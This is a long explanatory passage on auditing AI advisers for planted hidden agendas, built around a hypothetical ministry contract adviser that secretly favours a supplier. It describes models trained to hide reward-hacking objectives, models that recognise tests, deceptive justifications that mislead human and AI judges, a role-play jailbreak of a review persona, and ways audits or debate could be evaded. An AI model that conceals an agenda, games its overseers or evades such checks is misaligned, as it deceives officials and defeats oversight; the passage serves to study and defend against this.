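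The method may also reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions contained signs of this suspicion in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was less than 1% for conversations with ordinary users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. If the adviser's activations showed that it recognised the ministry's audit, the ministry could not assume that the adviser ranked real tenders the same way.

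### Revealing behaviours and revealing an agenda

Researchers have tried both methods on a test model that Anthropic designed in 2025 to have many odd habits with a single cause. It puts chocolate in recipes, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. Its training data included invented documents, supposedly from Oxford researchers, about 52 biases in the reward models that score an AI's answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Dietz's team tested their honest persona on a version of the same model.

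The model poses a puzzle similar to the contractor's, because each of its habits looks arbitrary until somebody works out what they have in common. It does not have a hidden agenda in the contractor's sense, though, because it serves no outside principal.

Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to a version based on Llama and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. For one of the 16, the model had been trained only on descriptions of the behaviour, not on examples of it. The answers never mentioned the purpose of the behaviours, which was to get high scores from a reward model. This may be because the adapter had been trained to report one behaviour at a time.

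Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. An AI auditor could talk to the model and read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. An audit counted as a success only if the auditor discovered that the model had learned that its habits exploited errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that identified this as an example of a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

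The two results aren't directly comparable, because the base models differ and one figure counts behaviours while the other counts audits. Still, they show that an auditor can learn a lot about what a model does without learning why it does it, and can also identify the purpose without finding more of the behaviours.

Suppose the ministry learns that its adviser gives one supplier extra quality points in close contests. That would be reason enough to stop using the adviser, but the ministry still would not know whether it also marks down dangerous rivals or recommends convenient contract terms, or who arranged the favouritism. If the ministry discovered several of these habits, an official might notice that they all benefit the same company.

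In the simplest version of the contract adviser, the contractor altered some old rankings without writing down why, so the model may have learned only that a certain name goes with a higher score. In that case, the weights would not contain the contractor's motive, and an autoencoder could not find it. A broader agenda, such as helping the supplier prosper, requires the model to represent the supplier's interests, so an autoencoder could reveal more.

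The auditor succeeded without being able to search the training data, but the researchers had made the verbaliser from a copy of the test model, which had been trained on the invented documents. Some of the verbaliser's descriptions named the Oxford study, as Dietz's honest persona sometimes did. The result is still evidence that a verbaliser can reveal an objective even when it is made from a model trained to conceal that objective. As with the persona, though, the result may not carry over to an adviser that learned only from examples.

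If each audit had a 13% chance of success, ten independent audits would have about a 75% chance of at least one success. The ministry would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right. If it could search the training data, it might not need the autoencoder. When the researchers gave their auditor the pre-training text, which included the invented documents, searching it worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When they provided all the training data, the auditor concentrated on the later stages, which didn't contain the documents, and did worse. In that case, the autoencoder improved its success rate.

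### How far to trust the descriptions

Autoencoders produce descriptions that contain made-up details, such as one for a passage about Korean historical records that named a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more reliable if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The error rate for claims about what the model is thinking is unknown because they are harder to check than claims about the text.

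A description is likely to get specific details wrong, such as a supplier's name. If the supplier is one of the bidders, its name is also in the text the adviser is reading, so an honest adviser's activations would contain it too. The auditor would need to find something that the bid doesn't explain, such as repeated references to this bidder having to win. The auditor could then put another company's name on the same bid and check whether those references switched to the new company or disappeared.

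A short final stage of training can reduce invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an AI judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method also works only on claims the judge can check against the text.

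Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify a weakness in the training objective, which can give the same reward to two descriptions with different meanings. Suppose an activation were a single number. One description might fit activations of −1 and 1 equally well, while another fits a bell-shaped spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best single guess for either is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the verbaliser would get the same reward for both. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations that could fit it. In three model families, it slowed the growth of invented claims without making the descriptions less informative.

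The choice of layer can decide whether an audit succeeds. The autoencoder that revealed the test model's objective read a layer just before the middle, where earlier research had located the relevant activity. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through described some of the model's individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown agenda would have no earlier research to guide the choice of layer. Bazzani and Mossing partly solved this for Qwen3 by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. This version worked about as well as the original or better on most of their tests.

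More training does not always help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less informative on two tests, one about the historical period of a text and the other about the method behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. An auditor therefore can't rely on the reconstruction score to tell when an autoencoder is most useful.

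The ministry most wants to know whether the adviser would have chosen differently if another company had submitted the bid, but autoencoders seem to be poor tools for answering this type of question. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. An AI judge then used a description of the activation to assess whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's success barely improved after the early rounds of training, and changes to the method did not help.

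One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that autoencoders and similar tools were no better than reading the conversation at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The auditor should therefore run the paired-case test and use the descriptions mainly to decide which factor to change.

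When researchers made test scenarios more realistic, or pushed the model's activations away from the suspicion of being tested, the descriptions mentioned that suspicion less often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between a test and real use, but raises the more general doubt that a description can reliably accompany a state without explaining what the state does. If references to "a trusted bidder" appeared whenever the supplier was winning, the ministry would still have to find out whether they reflected favouritism or a good delivery record.

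The method sometimes reveals knowledge that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the texts alone, so these tests may be weak evidence of what autoencoders can add for more capable models.

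### Questions about activations, and the honest persona

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its trainers use activations from texts whose content they know, so they can check its answers. An auditor could ask it whether the adviser's activations represented who submitted the bid, instead of hoping that a general description would include this.

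Oracles were the best of the activation-reading tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. In their February 2026 results, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle's help, and in none with ordinary conversation. But that model had learned the bias from documents, and activation-reading tools helped less with models that had learned from demonstrations, as the contract adviser did.

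The question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up reasons for a model's behavior. The researchers give more weight to a description that mentions a suspicious idea unprompted. The ministry could first use an autoencoder to look for ideas, then ask an oracle the same question about several bidders, only one of whom it suspects.

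Split Personality Training, the method behind the honest persona, instead adds weights that make the model review its own answer. These weights stay off while the model does its normal work, so unlike retraining the whole model for candour, they cannot affect its answers. On Qwen3, Dietz and colleagues compared the persona with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activations to classify an answer as acceptable or not. For types of misconduct absent from the training examples, the persona was right 90.6% of the time and the probe 81.0%.

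It is less clear how much the persona relies on what the model was computing when it wrote the answer. In the most accurate version, the extra weights were also active while the model reread its answer, which changed the activations. When the researchers kept the weights off until the review began, overall accuracy on the reward-exploiting model fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. The persona was also bad at spotting made-up statistics unless it had trained on examples of them, perhaps because a model does not always represent internally that it is making something up. The persona could likewise miss an adviser's preference for a supplier if the adviser does not represent that preference internally.

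Text in the conversation can also manipulate the persona. An AI agent trying to get harmful answers past the persona succeeded after about four attempts on average, often by using a role-play about hypnosis. A one-sentence warning stopped such attacks on one model but not on another. The ministry would need to check that bidders had not hidden similar text in their bids.

### What the auditor needs

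None of these methods works through an ordinary chat window.

| Method | What the auditor must be able to do | Clean base needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | Attach weights to the adviser and fine-tune many copies of its starting model | Yes, for best results |
| Natural language autoencoder | Read the adviser's activations and train two further models | No |
| Activation oracle | Read the adviser's activations and train a model to answer questions about them | No |
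| Split Personality Training | Attach weights to the adviser and train them on reviewed answers | No |

Developing an adapter takes a lot of resources because it requires hundreds of fine-tuned copies of a model. Once it exists, an auditor can easily attach it to any model with the same starting point, so the resources needed per model fall as the number of models to audit grows. Several ministries whose contractors had all fine-tuned the same public model could share one adapter.

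An autoencoder for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half to train on 16 high-end chips. Using it is also slow, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of words about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a text of more than about 10,000 fragments, and a set of tender documents could easily be longer. The ministry's laboratory could instead concentrate on the positions where the adviser writes a quality score.

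The laboratory might not have to train its own autoencoder. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that an autoencoder usually still works after the model it was made for has been lightly fine-tuned. Only the largest model's reconstructions became noticeably worse. They also used autoencoders to describe how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's, and report largely positive results in recovering the purpose of the fine-tuning from those descriptions. If the contractor started from a public model that already has an autoencoder, the laboratory could run the adviser and the original on the same bids and read a description of how their activations differ, provided the original doesn't have the hidden agenda too.

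The makers trained the test models not to confess under questioning, but did not train them to defeat an adapter or an autoencoder. As with candour training, a contractor could train a model against any published version of these tools, so the laboratory would do better to train its own version and keep it private.

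## Whether people and other models can judge a deceptive explanation

Officials who award contracts will rarely have an introspection adapter or an autoencoder. They will mostly read the contract adviser's justification and decide whether it is convincing. The argument for requiring explanations assumes that a checker can recognise a bad one, an ability the detection formula represents by d. Experiments with people and AI judges suggest that d is often low when the checker only reads the text.

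### How people respond to false reasons

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment, meaning the researchers committed to their main analysis in advance. The experiment collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 participants. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

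About half the participants rated news headlines and the others rated trivia. The final version of the study, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), analysed the 589 people who rated headlines. The trivia may be less reliable, since one sample item counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange. The effects below are in points on the five-point scale.

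| Deceptive feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong verdict caused most of the harm, but adding the reason increased that harm by more than 40%. Participants also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may partly reflect the limits of the rating scale. Someone who already thinks a headline is probably true can raise their rating only a little when the AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when the AI disagrees.

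Participants' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason did not logically support the verdict than when it did, about as much as giving a reason had raised it on average. For true headlines, invalid logic made no statistically reliable difference. People who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer, were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may itself have made them feel well informed.

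An official who is good at spotting bad logic would probably find nothing wrong with the adviser's justification in the school-meals tender, because its logic is sound. The criteria reward varied menus, and the supplier's menus are varied, but the adviser has given them more points than they deserve.

### When wrong answers are most convincing

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used harder questions and a newer model. Its 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions, every one with an AI system's answer and explanation. The answer was wrong for 30 questions and right for 10. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, averaging about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones.

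That small gap came mostly from people who used their own knowledge. On average, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation, and the average ratings were then 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust also depended on the question.

| Type of question | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
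|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

On hard questions, and in business and medicine, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. This is a problem for the ministry, because a close tender is a hard question and much of it is about business. Education helped only a little. People with doctoral or professional degrees lowered their trust by 0.56 points when the answer was wrong, compared with 0.26 for people who stopped at high school, but their trust in wrong answers still averaged 4.31.

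The most persuasive explanations resembled an expert's report, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and appeals to emotion generally worked less well. The ranking of particular style combinations is unreliable, since each of the 126 possible combinations had only about 50 ratings of wrong answers. Officials cannot treat the general pattern as a warning sign, because an honest procurement report is also neutral and full of figures.

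The participants rated their trust in an online survey with no contract at stake, so officials who have to defend an award might be more careful. Fan and colleagues suggest that software should verify every figure and citation before a reader sees the explanation, but they did not test this.

### AI judges

AI judges could read far more justifications than officials can, but they were easy to mislead in early experiments. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had four language models write over 10,000 misleading explanations about answers to exam questions. GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether an answer was right nearly 70% of the time on its own, but only about 20% of the time after reading a misleading explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models were slightly harder to mislead.

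*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations made wrong answers more convincing to people and to two of three AI evaluators. The explanations often reframed the question, selected favourable evidence or exaggerated their certainty. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reported that all 14 AI judges tested gave inflated scores to wrong mathematical solutions that were worded persuasively, and that the bias remained when the judges compared two solutions.

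Newer judges still have the problem, even when the explanation is not especially persuasive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. The judges could see each image, so they could have checked the answer. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29.7% of those with an ordinary one. Explanations built on 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary ones. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation made it accept the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases.

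The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. A method called signal detection theory separates how well a judge distinguishes right from wrong from how readily it accepts an answer. Let W be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

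criterion = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

With the average rates above, discrimination barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, while the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without making them clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, but Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images. Cai and colleagues tried countermeasures such as telling judges to be cautious or to solve the problem first, but these gave limited and inconsistent protection.

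### How an explanation requirement can help a hidden agenda

If officials read explanations without checking them, requiring explanations can make a hidden agenda more effective. Suppose the officials behave like the average judge in the image experiment and review 1,000 rankings, 10 of which the agenda has changed. Without explanations, they would reject about 4 of the 10 biased rankings and 231 of the 990 honest ones. With explanations, they would reject about 3 biased rankings and 125 honest ones. The ministry would probably consider the requirement a success because it would have over 100 fewer needless disputes, even though it would catch fewer biased rankings.

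Judges can do better if they answer a different question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of why a computer system had refused a request. In one example, a family is ineligible for public housing because its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home. A model mentions only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the system would refuse it again.

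Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left a person who acted on them with another refusal. When asked whether the reasons were correct, AI judges approved nearly all of these failed explanations. A strong judge identified many of them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

Like the housing application, a bid can have two serious weaknesses. If the adviser says that one change would have let the runner-up win, but the runner-up still loses when an auditor tests that change, the adviser may have innocently left out the second weakness. The adviser should therefore have to list every change the runner-up would have needed to win.

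### One adviser or two

Officials might also judge a justification better if a second AI adviser attacked it. Researchers compare two arrangements, consultancy and debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can often question the adviser. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. The contract adviser is a consultant, but the ministry could set up a debate by adding an adviser that argued for the runner-up.

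Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. In consultancy, a lone adviser argues its case and can leave out whatever doesn't suit it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, and notes that many of the human judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), one of these studies found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

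In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 participants judged whether each claim was true before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The consultancy average hides two very different results. The researchers' breakdown implies that when the lone adviser was right, accuracy rose from about 62% to 84%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from about 61% to 37%, and half of the judgments that had been correct became incorrect. If q is the share of cases in which a lone adviser is right, consultancy and debate are equally accurate when

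84q + 37(1 − q) = 70,

which gives q ≈ 0.7. A lone adviser that is right more often than that would produce better decisions on average than a debate, if people responded to it in the same way. An adviser with a rare hidden agenda might be right 99% of the time. The ministry should therefore save debates for the tenders where it has reason for suspicion, such as close contests involving the supplier. In the rankings that the agenda has changed, the difference between 37% and 70% would be very valuable.

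The largest recent human experiment is consistent with this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With about 100 people in each of the five conditions, the 9-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance.

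Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined several people's judgments in a vote weighted by each person's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not help. The ministry could easily copy this method by having three officials read both sides and vote separately.

### Debates with AI judges

Replacing the human judges with AI made debate much less dependable. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically reliable. A larger panel of AI judges was no more accurate. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels only when the judges were different models. When every judge was a copy of the same model, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's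 answer, whether or not their own was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and also acted as the critic, and the weaker model was the judge. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

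The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic and took the criticism on trust. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is consistent with how readers respond to a single adviser's explanation. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so the ministry could get most of the benefit from one written critique.

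### Where opposition fails

Both sides in the experiments were trying to win, but the ministry's second adviser may share the first's hidden agenda. It could then raise a weak objection and let it fail, and the officials would trust the award more than if they had held no debate. The ministry should at least buy the second adviser from an unrelated company, since the same principal is unlikely to have influenced both. The ministry could also test the second adviser by inserting errors into old justifications, half favouring the suspected supplier and half favouring other companies. If the adviser found 80% of the errors that favoured other companies but only 40% of those that favoured the supplier, the ministry should replace it.

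A second adviser might also be honest but lack the relevant facts. Much of the early evidence for debate comes from experiments in which debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning. If neither the judge nor the second adviser can see the supplier's delivery records, the adviser can question a claim about punctuality but cannot refute it.

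The argument may also be too long to check. Researchers call long arguments "obfuscated" when they contain a flaw that nobody can easily find. In the school-meals tender, the adviser could split the quality score into marks for 30 dishes and add a tenth of a point to each. The second adviser could dispute every mark, but no single correction would change the result, and few officials would read all 30 disputes.

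Critics can also exploit a judge's preference for long texts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker AI judge would accept. Without a critic, the model increasingly persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions. Training the model to act as a critic too kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early trials with no word limit for the critic, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it sometimes left the critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

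### What a rival could refute in the school-meals tender

Suppose the ministry gives the second adviser both bids, the criteria and the first adviser's justification, and asks it to argue for the runner-up. The second adviser's chance of success depends on what the first adviser claimed.

| The contract adviser's claim | What the rival needs | Can the rival refute a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's price earns 44 points | The scoring formula | Yes, by repeating the calculation |
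| Only the supplier describes its allergy procedures in detail | Both bids | Yes, by citing the page where the runner-up does so |
| Better allergy procedures would have won the runner-up the contract | Permission to rerun the adviser | Yes, by changing the bid and running it again |
| The supplier has always delivered on time | Delivery records from past customers | Only with access to the records |
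| The menu plan deserves 23 points for quality | An agreed standard for marking menus | Rarely, since honest markers may differ by 3 points |

The hidden agenda operates through the last claim, where the rival is weakest. The rival can argue that the plan deserves 20 points, but because its job is to oppose, it would argue for a lower score even if 23 were fair. An official who learns only that the rival disagrees therefore learns almost nothing about whether 23 is fair.

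The rival can make a stronger case if it has the adviser's earlier scores. It might find that another company's menu plan, with equally varied dishes and equally thorough allergy procedures, received 20 points in the spring. The official could then enter the spring plan in the current tender under the supplier's name, run the adviser again, and see whether the plan receives 20 points or 23.

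## Who can demand explanations, and from whom

An official who wants to rerun the spring menu plan under the supplier's name needs the adviser's earlier scores, another company's bid and permission to run the adviser again. The contractor could refuse unless a law or the contract requires it to cooperate. Existing rules may require a company to explain a decision to the person it affects, document a model for a regulator, or open the model to an independent auditor. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to deal with errors, discrimination and catastrophic accidents, so the rules would expose a planted agenda only incidentally.

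### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, and the EU Court of Justice confirmed that it is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

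A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to pay. When she asked why, the credit company told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score it showed her indicated very good credit, so the explanation contradicted the decision. An expert appointed by an Austrian court said that the company should disclose her data, the formula and her value on each factor. The expert said it should also list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

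The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had "actually applied", so the explanation must be faithful as well as plausible. The company also had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had shown her. But the court did not order it to give her everything on the expert's list, because a complex formula would not be an intelligible explanation. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

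There is no sign that the credit company had a hidden agenda. CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation did not match the outcome, but anyone who planted an agenda would make sure the two matched.

The GDPR would not help most losing bidders, since it protects people, not companies. EU procurement law does entitle a losing bidder to ask for the relative advantages of the winning bid. But the ministry would probably copy these from the adviser's justification, so the rival would receive the same praise of the supplier's varied menus.

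The EU's AI Act contains a newer right, described in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. People can ask an organisation for an explanation when it uses a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

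The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may know no more about a hidden agenda than the person asking. A bank that bought a corrupted scoring system could honestly pass on the system's false reasons. The contract adviser probably isn't covered. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) lists the areas in which the law treats stand-alone systems as high-risk, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, but not public procurement.

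Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act, but it will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until that date, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even then, the amended law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The GDPR right applies now, but in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

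### Why one explanation seldom reveals a pattern

A rival that lost the school-meals tender by one point would learn that the supplier scored higher for quality, which happens all the time in honest tenders. Suppose the supplier takes part in 60 tenders where the top two bids are almost equally good. An honest adviser would choose the supplier in about half of them, and a corrupt one in 80%. If a rival thought there was a 10% chance that the adviser was corrupt, losing one tender should raise that to only about 15%.

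Someone who could see all 60 results would be in a far better position. If the supplier had won 48 of them, that would be about 100,000 times more likely with the corrupt adviser than with the honest one. An innocent bias could produce the same pattern, but the pattern would easily justify an investigation.

Similarly, CK's expert wanted a year of scores because one score cannot show whether the company applied its formula consistently. After the ruling, a court or regulator may see other people's data that CK may not, so it can more easily look for a pattern. But a regulator that examines only CK's complaint may never compare it with anyone else's.

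*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that people first ask for an explanation and then complain to a regulator if it suggests a breach. It also recommends that companies give explanations without waiting for a request. This would help regulators combine cases, but people who are given a good cover story have no reason to complain. To find a hidden agenda, a regulator would do better to collect every ranking in a given period, including those nobody disputed.

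### Documents for a regulator

Regulators can demand things that individuals cannot. The AI Omnibus lets the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the AI Act, order companies to explain their systems and give access to them. The office can also make a company preserve data and documents, inspect its premises, question its staff and appoint independent auditors. A company that gives false or incomplete answers may be fined. With these powers, the office could obtain the kind of internal records that exposed the contrived reason in the US census case.

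The AI Office has these powers mainly over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If the contractor fine-tuned another company's model, a national authority would be responsible instead. FPF notes that several countries have not yet appointed one.

The regulator would also need to suspect a breach of the AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. An adviser that a contractor trained to mislead officials might fall under this ban, but courts would have to decide whether a small bonus in a close tender is enough.

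In the United States, the main rules apply to the largest developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarize the state laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the federal agreement, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed.

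| Rule | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
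| White House commitments | Adopt internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

None of these appears to require anyone to look for a planted loyalty. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A secretly loyal model that helped stage a coup might pose such a risk, but one that shifted contracts to a supplier probably would not.

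Some of SB 53's duties could still expose a loyalty indirectly. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. This should make it harder for a rogue employee to plant a loyalty, but an executive may be the person who authorises changes. In some circumstances, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls. This duty would not cover a model that is loyal to its developer's chief executive and deceives only its users.

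The whistleblower protections may be more useful. If someone planting a hidden agenda needs help from engineers, one of them could report the plan before there is a finished model to audit. But the engineer would have to consider whether a model's loyalty to one supplier, or even one politician, was a danger of the kind the law covers.

### Who chooses the auditor

An audit will do little to expose a hidden agenda if the principal controls the audit. In the ministry's case, the contractor might choose a friendly auditor, limit its access and hope to hire it again. The minister might also have arranged with the contractor to favour the supplier. An auditor who reported only to the minister could then find the agenda without anyone else learning about it, so the audits should also go to a body the ministry does not control, such as a parliamentary audit office.

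The White House commitments leave AI companies to hire their own auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to do so by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls were due. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this gap a giant loophole. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter accreditation rules, but her question is reasonable. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own controls without checking whether the model served the chief executive.

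Under the AI Omnibus, when certain high-risk systems need outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to an approved testing body and the developer pays. This gives the developer less chance to choose a lenient auditor. However, the tests check compliance with the AI Act and need not include a search for hidden loyalties.

### An auditor outside the executive

Government audits do not solve the problem if a model is secretly loyal to the government doing the auditing. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a 2026 commentary by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive branch has good reason to look for models loyal to AI companies or foreign states, but no incentive to look for models loyal to itself.

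A hidden agenda in one model could affect all three branches of government, because they increasingly use the same few models. Congressional staff use ordinary commercial chatbots to research policies, summarise bills and draft memos. A model could influence members of Congress through which option it lists first or which evidence it includes, without any single memo looking suspicious.

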